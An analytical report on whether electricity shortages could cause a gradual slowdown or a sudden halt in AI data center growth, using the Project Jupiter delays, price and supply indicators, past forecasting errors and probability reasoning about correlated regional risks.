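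On 24 September, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause excusing a company from its obligations when something beyond its control goes wrong. KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, a Reuters story, says Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening, and did not want to leave the project. Reuters could not verify Bloomberg's report. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, and Blue Owl, which owns the developer, said the notice didn't change anyone's financial commitments. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* also reports that Oracle denied it was pulling out. The notice is therefore evidence of an expected delay and a dispute over who would pay for it.

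Journalists who toured the Project Jupiter campus in October found buildings near completion and more than 4,000 workers. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) describes the power plant site as empty except for a truck carrying eight sample tanks. An Oracle executive estimated that the campus would need 7,000 fuel cells.

The permit was then delayed again. Oracle announced a new design in October that it said would cut emissions by about 35%, and the state needed time to review it. On 3 November, the state and the developers asked to cancel a public hearing set for 7 December, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). The state's environment department said it could not estimate how long the review would take. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, plans to pause large data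 center development on her first day in office.

Project Jupiter shows how an owner can end up with a finished building and no power. But it doesn't show that Oracle has idle chips, since Oracle may not have ordered chips for this site yet or could install them elsewhere. One campus is also a small part of the industry. It would be much more alarming if a dozen campuses were in the same position and their owners had nowhere else to put the hardware.

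### Prices and volumes

When something runs short, its price and the amount sold are more informative together than separately. If turbine prices and deliveries both rise, buyers are getting more supply by paying more. Power becomes more expensive, and growth slows but continues. If prices keep rising while deliveries stay flat, spending more no longer produces more power, and the industry has reached a hard limit, at least for now. If prices and deliveries both fall, the likely cause is weak demand.

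Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply:

$$\text{elasticity} = \frac{\text{percentage change in volume}}{\text{percentage change in price}}$$

If prices rise by 50% and volume rises by 20%, the elasticity is 0.4. If the next 50% price rise raises volume by only 2%, the elasticity drops to 0.04. A drop like that would be a better warning of a halt than either price rise alone.

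Most of the evidence from 2026 shows both prices and volumes rising. Transformers and power regulators have had the second-highest inflation since 2020 among 47 categories of American producer prices, David Goldman reports. Meanwhile, large AI sites kept opening. GE Vernova's bookings for power generators doubled to $200 billion, but it plans to increase turbine output by only 20% by 2028. Manufacturers are wary of building new factories and will mostly expand existing ones, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter summary of an IEA report.

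PJM's July 2026 auction came closest to a hard limit, since it reached the maximum price but attracted little new supply. But because the price was capped, the result doesn't show how much supply a higher price would have attracted. Turbine deliveries are also hard to interpret because of long lead times. If a turbine takes five years to arrive, deliveries can't respond to this year's price, so flat deliveries don't yet prove a hard limit. Power sources that companies can obtain within months are more useful to watch, such as rented generators, batteries and agreements to use less power at peak times. If the supply of these stops growing as prices rise, a halt is closer.

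The gas supply for Project Jupiter is a small test of this kind. Nexithon Technologies cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle may bring in gas by truck at about four times the price of pipeline gas, as it already does at a site near Salt Lake City. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million British thermal units (Btu) and the fuel cells need 6.5 million Btu for each MWh, trucked gas would cost an extra $59 per MWh, or about $1.3 billion a year at full load. Oracle could probably afford that, since depreciation on 2.45 GW of AI hardware would be about $19 billion a year at Bernstein's rate.

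Supplying the whole campus by truck would be harder. If each truck carried 400 million Btu, Oracle would need about 950 deliveries a day, or one every 90 seconds. Trucked gas might start the first building, but the full campus almost certainly needs the pipeline. Oracle also can't buy the air permit, so it can only change the design, which it has done, and wait.

### Ten indicators

The predictions in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has observed the months before an industry-wide halt.

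| Indicator | In a gradual slowdown | Before a sudden halt | Latest reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the record site to double | Lengthens from 10 months towards 20 | No new record, and other large sites stop growing too | About 13 months, from the first and latest records (August 2024 to November 2026) | Developers prefer several smaller sites |
| Gigawatts switched on per quarter, against plan | Below plan, but more than a year earlier | Falls for several quarters in most regions | Average of 1.9 GW a quarter at 93 large sites over two years (Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026); half on time until 2028 (Goldman Sachs forecast, August 2026) | Unrealistic plans, too few chips or workers |
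| Ratio of cancelled to delayed projects | Low and fairly steady | Rises quickly, even for sites under construction | No separate figures in Sightline's 30–50% forecast for 2026 | Speculators give up, or a project changes tenant |
| Chips delivered but not powered | A small share, for a few months | Grows quickly at several companies | No reliable count (The Week, October 2026) | Late cooling or networking equipment |
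| Chip orders cut for lack of sites | Buyers postpone some deliveries | Many buyers cancel at once | Chipmakers had not sounded an alarm (The Week, October 2026) | Weak demand, or a better chip due soon |
| Price of grid capacity | Rises and attracts new plants | Stays very high and attracts almost none | At PJM's maximum, with 525 MW of new resources (July 2026) | Price caps, slow connection studies |
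| Price of turbines | Rises along with deliveries | Rises while deliveries stay flat | GE Vernova's bookings doubled to $200 billion (August 2026) | Orders from customers outside AI |
| Price of rented computing | Falls more slowly than usual as chips age | Jumps, even for old chips | $2.40 an hour for an H100 (2026), but no trend | Memory shortage, sudden rise in demand |
| Hours of forced curtailment | Tens a year, at peak times | Hundreds a year, or outside peak seasons | No industry-wide figure | Extreme weather, power plant failures |
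| Share of planned capacity under moratoria | Small enough for projects to move elsewhere | More than half, including sites with on-site generation | Up to about a quarter of planned US AI capacity, if all of Texas counts (December 2026) | Objections to water use, noise or electricity bills |

In the first reading, the record grew 4.4-fold in 27 months, from 237 MW in August 2024 to the 1,037 MW that Epoch AI gave for New Carlisle in November 2026. It therefore doubled about every 13 months on average, or every 11 months if the end point is the 946 MW record of June 2026. Both figures are longer than Epoch's ten-month estimate, which suggests a mild slowdown. However, two end points are weak evidence of a trend, and 13 months is still within the estimate's uncertainty.

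The record can also stand still while the industry grows. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to set a computing record in July, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, and expected no site to beat it until October 2027. But it also expected three other sites to reach around a million each by the middle of November 2026. The record alone would show no growth for 15 months, despite the capacity added at those three sites.

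Gigawatts switched on are a better measure of the industry, but they reflect changes late. CNN's report gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to build a data center, so the capacity that opened in late 2026 comes mostly from decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Construction starts give an earlier warning, and proposals come earlier still, but proposals cost very little to make. *Giant data centers* (2026), by the data center research group Uptime Institute, found that proposals for sites above 100 MW continued at a record level in the first half of 2026. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% to 64%, which may mean that developers were already looking for other places to build.

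A large number of cancellations can also be misleading. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, expects developers to build only 180 GW of the 565 GW they are planning. By his count, the 565 GW is more than ten times the industry's present power, so developers could cancel two thirds of their plans and still more than triple that power over the next decade. A cancellation is more serious if the developer had already started building or signed a power contract.

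Even a real cancellation may not remove any capacity. ProLift reports that Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to 2 GW. But Epoch AI lists an Abilene expansion by the same builder, Crusoe, with Microsoft as the user and the first computing due in September 2027. This may be the same expansion with a new tenant.

Unpowered chips would probably be the best single warning, because they directly show that power has fallen behind hardware. They would also appear early, before a power shortage frightened lenders. But they are hard to count. In The Week's summary, Asa Fitch of the *Wall Street Journal* suspects that even chipmakers can't tell how much data center capacity is under construction and how much is idle. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg worries that AI companies could end up with more chips than they have sites for, especially as first-time developers are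 building almost half of the American pipeline. Neither gives a count of unpowered chips. Satellite photographs don't help much, because they can show that a building is finished but not whether the chips inside are running. Epoch AI's public tracker covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to its *AI data centers*.

Moratoria are better measured by how much planned data center capacity they cover than by the usual count. ProLift counts more than 100 active moratoria, but a hundred in rural counties with no planned data centers would matter less than one in Texas. New York's moratorium matters little because the 12 GW of large projects waiting in the state equals about 1% of the data center capacity requested nationwide.

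### Other causes of slower growth

A shortage of memory chips would slow the same indicators as a shortage of power. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who says memory costs have risen roughly fivefold since early 2025. A memory shortage would leave data centers with electricity but no chips to use it, whereas a power shortage would leave chips idle. But both shortages can exist at once in different places, and a company that expects its site to be late may order fewer chips, which would hide the power shortage.

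The memory shortage should also end sooner than the power shortage. According to currentclimatedp, the IEA gives lead times of one to two years for high-end memory and five years for gas turbines. If growth recovers as soon as memory becomes cheaper, power was not what was limiting it. If chips instead pile up without power to run them, power probably was the limit, or has since become it.

A shortage of money is harder to distinguish from a shortage of power. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow or use their savings to keep building at that pace. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. If money ran short, developers with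 permits and a grid connection would not start building, and some would sell their land or their places in the turbine queue. Prices for the land and the places would fall, whereas a power shortage would keep them high.

Financing and power problems can also occur in the same project. According to ProLift, talks over the Abilene expansion stalled because of both financing and the utility's timelines. A lender may refuse a loan because the power is late, so a delay attributed to financing may be caused by a lack of electricity.

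Weak demand would be easier to recognise. Customers would rent fewer chips, rents would fall, and some chips that have power would sit idle. Developers would have little reason to pay four times the usual price for gas. In a power shortage, rents for working chips should stay level or rise, even for older models.

The training pauses that AI developers made for safety in 2026 may delay new models, but construction continues and new power keeps coming online. A developer that pauses training still has its chips and electricity, and can use them to serve customers. A drop in AI progress without a drop in new power should therefore not count as evidence of a power limit. A pause of a few weeks is too short to affect a site that takes two years to build, though a long one might lead a developer to order less computing.

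Changes in the law can shift the measurements in the other direction. On 1 December, Congress passed a permitting bill that sets deadlines for federal agencies and limits the time for court challenges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). If the president signs it, more projects may open on time even though turbines and transformers are as scarce as before. The bill would probably do little for Project Jupiter's air permit, because the state issues it.

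### How much should one sign change a forecast?

Suppose someone puts the probability of a sudden halt at 10% and then sees a sign that is three times as likely before a halt as in a gradual slowdown. Out of 100 possible futures, 10 lead to a halt and 90 don't. If the sign appears in 60% of the futures with a halt and 20% of the others, it appears in 6 futures with a halt and 18 without one. The probability of a halt therefore rises to 6 out of 24, or 25%.

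The same calculation is shorter in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the sign multiplies them by three:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 3} = 25\%$$

So even after a fairly strong warning, a gradual slowdown or no slowdown is still three times as likely as a halt. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability of a halt to 50%. Oracle's notice, the pipeline delay and the late air permit all concern one campus, so they shouldn't count as three signs. Articles that repeat the same Goldman Sachs estimate add no further evidence.

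The absence of a sign is also evidence, provided someone would have noticed the sign had it appeared. In the same example, the sign is absent in 4 of the 10 futures with a halt and 72 of the 90 without one, so not seeing it lowers the probability of a halt from 10% to about 5%. Nobody reliably counts unpowered chips, so the lack of reports about them is not very reassuring.

Most of the autumn 2026 readings justify a factor smaller than three. Late projects are common in both scenarios, so Goldman Sachs's estimate might be 1.2 times as likely before a halt as before a slowdown, which would raise a 10% probability of a halt to just under 12%. The growth in the IEA's satellite count is only weak evidence against a halt, because it reflects decisions made up to two years earlier. A sharp rise in unpowered chips at several large companies, with no spare sites to move them to, would justify a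 factor of three or more.

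## Why is it hard to forecast which of the two will happen?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated computing's electricity use. Around 2000, some predicted a surge that didn't come, and twenty years later most planners failed to predict a large increase. Today's forecasters know much more about data centers, but most of their models leave out the events that could cause a sudden halt.

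### The surge that didn't come

In May 1999, *Forbes* published Peter Huber and Mark Mills's article "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article, which claims that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data takes about a pound of coal. In a longer report, Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and all computing equipment used 13%. He expected computing's share to reach half within a decade. His sponsor was an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, a coal group.

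Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked these numbers against measurements of real equipment. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of the country's electricity. Mills had assumed, for example, that a computer and its monitor draw 1,000 watts, when they drew 150 to 200. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it. He also pointed out that national electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995 than in the decade before, although internet use had grown rapidly.

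The press kept citing Mills's figures anyway. By 2010 data centers used about 2% of American electricity, according to NASEO, an association of state energy officials. That figure excludes home and office computers, but it is far below half.

Berkeley Lab's own reports show how often the trend has changed. In a summary of them, Shehabi (2025), in *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*, asks each time whether the latest trend would continue:

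| Report | Trend at the time | If it had continued | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Electricity use doubled from 2001 to 2006 | Another doubling by 2011 | Nearly flat from 2008 to 2014 |
| 2016 | Nearly flat from 2008 to 2014 | Flat until 2020 | Roughly tripled from 2014 to 2023 |

Electricity use stayed flat because operators could cut a lot of waste. In 2007, many data centers drew two to three times as much electricity as their computers needed. Most of the extra went to cooling, and many servers sat nearly idle. Companies then moved their work to large cloud data centers, which cooled their servers more efficiently and used software to run several customers' programs on one machine.

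Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies can't repeat the biggest of these savings because they already use efficient sites. More efficient chips haven't reduced AI's electricity use so far either. What happened in the 2010s is therefore a poor reason to expect AI's power use to level off by itself.

### The growth planners missed

The 2016 Berkeley Lab report projected that American data centers would use only about 4% more electricity in 2020 than in 2014. Later estimates put their use at 58 TWh in 2014 (Berkeley Lab, 2025) and 76 TWh in 2018 (Crosier and colleagues). That is an increase of 31% in four years, before the AI boom began.

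Planners missed much more of the growth after 2020. In January 2023, McKinsey forecast that American data centers would need 35 GW by 2030, and by autumn 2024 it had raised that to more than 80 GW. Grid planners also raised their combined forecast of five-year growth in American peak demand, from 23 GW in 2022 to 38 GW in 2023, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. Such low forecasts give planners little reason to order turbines.

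Utilities traditionally forecast demand from the local economy. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains why this works badly for AI, whose demand depends on new chips, competition between developers, supply chains and government policy.

Forecasts have continued to rise. In early 2025 the IEA expected American data centers to use about 430 TWh in 2030. About a year later, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) used a broadly similar method and forecast 649 TWh, about 50% more.

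### How well did Epoch's 2024 forecast do?

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated how much power AI training could get by the end of the decade. Its forecasts can be compared with what companies have built so far:

| Forecast for 2030 | Latest figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 GW for AI in the United States | About 15 GW at the end of 2025 | Too low |
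| Single campuses of 1–5 GW | About 1 GW in November 2026 | Lower end reached four years early |
| 8 GW for the largest training run across several sites (range 2–45 GW) | Just over 100 MW for the largest known run | Too early to tell |

Epoch AI started from 3 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2023 and expected growth of about 47% a year, which would have given 6.5 GW two years later. The actual figure was an estimated 15 GW, more than twice the forecast. The comparison is inexact because the 15 GW is half of Epoch AI's estimate for all AI chips sold worldwide, some of which weren't yet in use. But even without a third of that capacity, the forecast would still be too low. At the recent pace, the United States will probably pass 30 GW in 2027.

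Epoch had calculated AI's share by subtraction. It assumed that all American data centers would grow by 15% a year from 40 GW, that those not used for AI would grow by 8% a year from 37 GW, and that AI would get the rest:

$$40 \times 1.15^6 - 37 \times 1.08^6 \approx 92 - 59 = 33 \text{ GW}$$

Epoch rounded this to 30. The result is very sensitive to the first growth rate. If data centers grow by 20% a year instead of 15%, AI gets about 61 GW, nearly twice as much. The second rate may also have been too high. *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* (Tom's Hardware) reports Gartner's estimate that conventional servers' electricity use grew by less than 1% worldwide in 2025.

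Epoch took the 15% figure largely from utilities and market analysts. It called its forecast conservative and assumed that nobody would build more power than those sources expected, so its forecast repeated their underestimates. This is a good reason not to treat several similar forecasts as independent evidence.

Epoch's forecast for single campuses looks more plausible than its forecast for training runs. The power capacity of the largest campus would reach 5 GW in late 2028 if it kept doubling every ten months, or in the summer of 2030 if it doubled every twenty. The power used by the largest training run would have to nearly triple every year to grow from 100 MW in August 2026 to 8 GW by the end of 2030.

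Another early forecast, *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, said that a run with ten times as many chips as GPT-5's would need a data center of 1 to 2.5 GW, which would take years to build. A data center at the lower end of that range now exists, but outsiders don't know whether any developer has used it for a single run of that size.

### Why current forecasts differ

Forecasts for 2028 and 2030 have wide ranges, and each range depends on a different assumption. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) and its 2026 update (Smith and colleagues, 2026) estimate how many servers companies will install and how much electricity each will use. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (EPRI, 2026) starts from existing, unfinished and announced data centers in each state. *The AI Power Surge* (CSIS) starts from investment.

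| Forecast | Result | Main assumption behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Shehabi and colleagues | 325–580 TWh in the United States in 2028 | All uncertain inputs are low, or all are high |
| Smith and colleagues | 521–843 TWh in the United States in 2030 | How hard AI servers work |
| EPRI | 9–17% of American electricity in 2030 | How many planned data centers open |
| IEA (2025) | 700–1,700 TWh worldwide in 2035 | How fast AI use grows and how severe bottlenecks are |
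| CSIS | Up to 84 GW for American AI in 2030 | Whether the investment boom lasts two, five, or at least eight years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median of 7.4% of American electricity for AI at the end of 2030 | Forecasters' own judgment |

The last figure is for AI alone, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with higher figures for all data centers. In Smith and colleagues' main scenario, data centers use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, which implies a national total of about 5,500 TWh. AI would then use about 407 TWh, equivalent to a constant draw of 46 GW.

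CSIS's two-year scenario, in which the surge in investment ended around early 2025, has already proved wrong, as AI companies have since spent far more. The five-year scenario, in which the boom fades after 2028, is still possible. In that case, growth would end for lack of investment, even if there were plenty of electricity.

The American ranges don't help much in estimating the chance that power limits will suddenly halt AI progress. Smith and colleagues left out grid power limits, supply shocks and new regulation because they thought quantifying them would require speculation. Even their lowest result is 2.7 times the 192 TWh that data centers used in 2024, and EPRI's lowest share is about twice today's. The IEA has a "Headwinds" case with slower AI adoption and local energy bottlenecks, in which demand levels off by 2035, but it doesn't give the case a probability.

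In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues judge that growth in computing at recent rates is "technically feasible until around 2030" without a fundamental bottleneck in energy production. They base this on studies of production capacity, investment and technical progress, and on investment plans such as OpenAI's $500 billion plan.

This judgment is reasonable as a claim that there could be enough power, but weaker as a forecast that AI companies will get it. The United States could build plenty of power plants and still fail to connect them in time. Bengio and colleagues list energy supply among the gaps in the evidence. They also published in February 2026, before New York's moratorium and the Texas audit.

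### A limit may not show in past growth

A forecaster who extends past growth assumes that the causes of that growth will continue. If a limit lies ahead, past data may contain almost no sign of it. Suppose power for AI starts at 10 GW. In one future it doubles every year, and in another it follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 400 GW:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
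| No limit, in GW | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Limit of 400 GW | 10 | 20 | 37 | 68 | 116 | 180 |

After three years, the gradual slowdown and the sudden stop differ by only 15%. Epoch's estimate for a single site can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and an error of that size in the industry's total could hide the difference until the fourth year.

This limit at least slows growth before stopping it. But if a grid operator connects every applicant until it runs out of spare capacity, growth figures look the same with or without the limit until the first refusal. To see such a limit coming, someone has to count the power plants, lines and customers directly, which is how PJM's reserve shortage came to light.

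### Forecasts change what companies build

If a utility believes a high forecast of electricity demand, it may build enough power plants to prevent the shortage that the forecast implied, so the lack of a shortage doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was bad. If the utility believes a low forecast, it builds little, and even moderate growth can then cause a shortage.

High forecasts can also lead to waste. Lovins (2025) warns that speculation about AI could lead the United States to overbuild by at least $100 billion. Koomey argues in *If you think new electricity load growth is a crisis, think again* that utilities encourage alarm about demand out of self-interest. American utilities do have an incentive to do this, because they usually earn a regulated return on what they build, but that doesn't show that a particular forecast is wrong. Duplicate applications for grid connections make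 true demand even harder to estimate.

Planners also have to decide what to build before anyone can forecast demand well. According to Shehabi, forecasts for the next three or four years can use chip orders and data centers under construction, but longer ones are "anyone's guess". A utility that wants a new gas plant in 2032 must order turbines now because the wait for them is so long. It can't yet know how many data centers will need the power, so some shortages and some overbuilding are almost certain.

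### Political decisions come in steps

In most forecasting models, supply changes a little each year, but a governor can stop new connections in a day. Texas did this in August 2026 and could reverse the decision just as quickly.

An average forecast can hide the possibility of a sudden stop. Suppose a state will add 10 GW next year unless it imposes a moratorium on all additions, which has a 30% chance of happening. The average forecast is 7 GW, but the state will add either 10 GW or nothing. A developer that orders enough chips for 7 GW will have too few if the state adds 10 GW, and nowhere to put them if it imposes the moratorium.

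Forecasters can estimate the chance of a moratorium from polls, elections and bills, but they have few past cases to learn from. Voters may also object more as data centers use more of their state's electricity. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that data centers will use between 39% and 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. In its medium scenario, they use more than a fifth of the electricity in eight states, up from only one, Virginia, today.

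### Outsiders can't see how much capacity is idle

If two regions each have 100 GW of connected data centers, but one uses 50 GW on average and the other uses 90 GW, the first may have a lot of room to run more chips on its existing connections, and the second almost none. Outsiders generally can't tell which situation a region is in.

Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their grid connection capacity on average, but say that the evidence is poor. At 50%, the electricity use in their main scenario would require 148 GW of connections in 2030. At 60%, it would require only about 124 GW. That difference of about 24 GW is larger than the 17 GW that the industry would have to add in an average year.

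The amount of work that chips do matters just as much. In Smith and colleagues' main scenario, AI servers that answer customers' requests run at 20% of their capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their maximum power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh of electricity use with the same number of chips, while cutting chip deliveries by 15% removes only 71 TWh.

Even present electricity use is uncertain. Gartner puts American data centers' use at about 204 TWh in 2026. If use grew steadily between Smith and colleagues' figures for 2024 and 2028, it would be close to 300 TWh that year. A forecaster who doesn't know which figure is right can't know how much spare capacity the power grid has left.

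Power figures for the largest sites also conflict. One Epoch AI page gives Colossus 2 about 946 MW and ranks it second in the world, while another gives it 1,246 MW and ranks it first. One page may be newer, but a forecast about the largest site could be judged true or false depending on which page someone checks.

### Five regions and one shared cause

To estimate the chance of an industry-wide halt, a forecaster also has to know whether regions are likely to stop together. Suppose AI gets its power in five regions of equal size, and each has a 10% chance in a given year that new power stops arriving. If the five risks are independent, the chance that all five regions stop is

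$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. Now add a 2% chance of a single event that would stop all five, such as a credit crisis. The total becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.02) \times (1 - 0.00001) \approx 2.001\%$$

Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. Doubling every regional risk to 20% raises the total only to 2.03%, whereas doubling the shared risk doubles the total. A forecaster could study each region's grid in detail and still learn very little about the chance of a worldwide halt.

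Local risks matter more if a halt requires only three of the five regions to stop, rather than all five. The chance that at least three stop independently in the same year is about 0.9%, and including the shared cause brings the chance of a halt to about 2.8%. If each regional risk were 20%, at least three would stop independently in about 6% of years, and local causes would be more likely than the shared one to cause a halt.

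A stop in one region can also make stops in other regions more likely. When Singapore closed to new data centers, developers went to Johor, which then began turning some of them down. In the example, there is a 41% chance that at least one region stops in a year. If each of the other four then had a 50% chance of following, all five would stop in about 2.6% of years, even without a shared shock.

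*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) recommends forecasts that combine the risks of individual projects with risks that affect many projects at once. The California Energy Commission already adjusts data center requests for how likely each project is, how quickly it will start and how much of its capacity it will use. But to model shared risks, forecasters need to know how often shared shocks happen, and there are few examples.

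One common rule estimates the yearly chance of something that hasn't happened in $n$ years as $1/(n+2)$. AI companies have been building on a large scale for about three years without an industry-wide halt, which gives a 20% chance of a halt each year. If all data centers since 2000 count, the period is about 26 years and the estimate falls below 4%. Both periods are defensible, so the rule doesn't narrow the forecast much.

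The dot-com crash is the closest thing to a test of what a financial shock would do. Investment in internet companies collapsed in 2000 and 2001, but the electricity use of data centers still doubled between 2000 and 2005, according to Shehabi. That is mildly reassuring, but five-year totals could hide a short pause in growth, and data centers were then much smaller and easier to power.

The chance of an industry-wide halt depends mostly on causes shared across regions, at least while regional stops remain uncommon. There is so little data on those causes that it would be hard to show that a yearly estimate of either 1% or 5% was wrong.

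### What a useful forecast question would specify

"Will power shortages halt AI by 2030?" is too vague to answer. Someone could say that the stop in Texas already counts, while someone else could insist that every data center in the world would have to close. A usable question specifies five things:

| Part of the question | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The industry | Worldwide |
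| Measure | Data center growth | New AI power capacity switched on per quarter, in GW |
| Size of fall | A halt | At least 75% below the average of the previous four quarters |
| Duration | Not stated | Two quarters in a row |
| Date | By 2030 | Starting before 1 January 2030 |

This question covers only a halt in new power. A loss of capacity that is already running needs a separate question, such as whether at least a third of the world's AI capacity will lose power for 30 days or more. Another question is needed on whether a power shortage was the cause, and indicators such as the price of rented chips could help answer it.

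Whoever writes the question also has to choose the source that will decide it, and specify what happens if that source changes its estimates. Epoch's tracker would be an obvious choice, but it covers less than half of the world's AI computing. If Epoch added many existing sites in one quarter, new capacity would appear to jump and then fall.

Even when the question is precise, forecasts of a rare event take a long time to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a halt a 2% chance each year and another gives it 10%. A year without a halt is only 1.09 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second (0.98 divided by 0.90). It would take 27 such years for that ratio to reach about ten.

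Forecasting questions about single regions would resolve sooner and could show how closely forecasters think the risks are linked. One could ask forecasters for the chance that PJM stops connecting large data centers in 2027, and then for that chance if Texas extends its stop for the whole year. A forecaster who answers 10% both times thinks the two risks are independent. One whose second answer is 40% thinks the same problem might reach both regions, or that developers leaving Texas might overload PJM.
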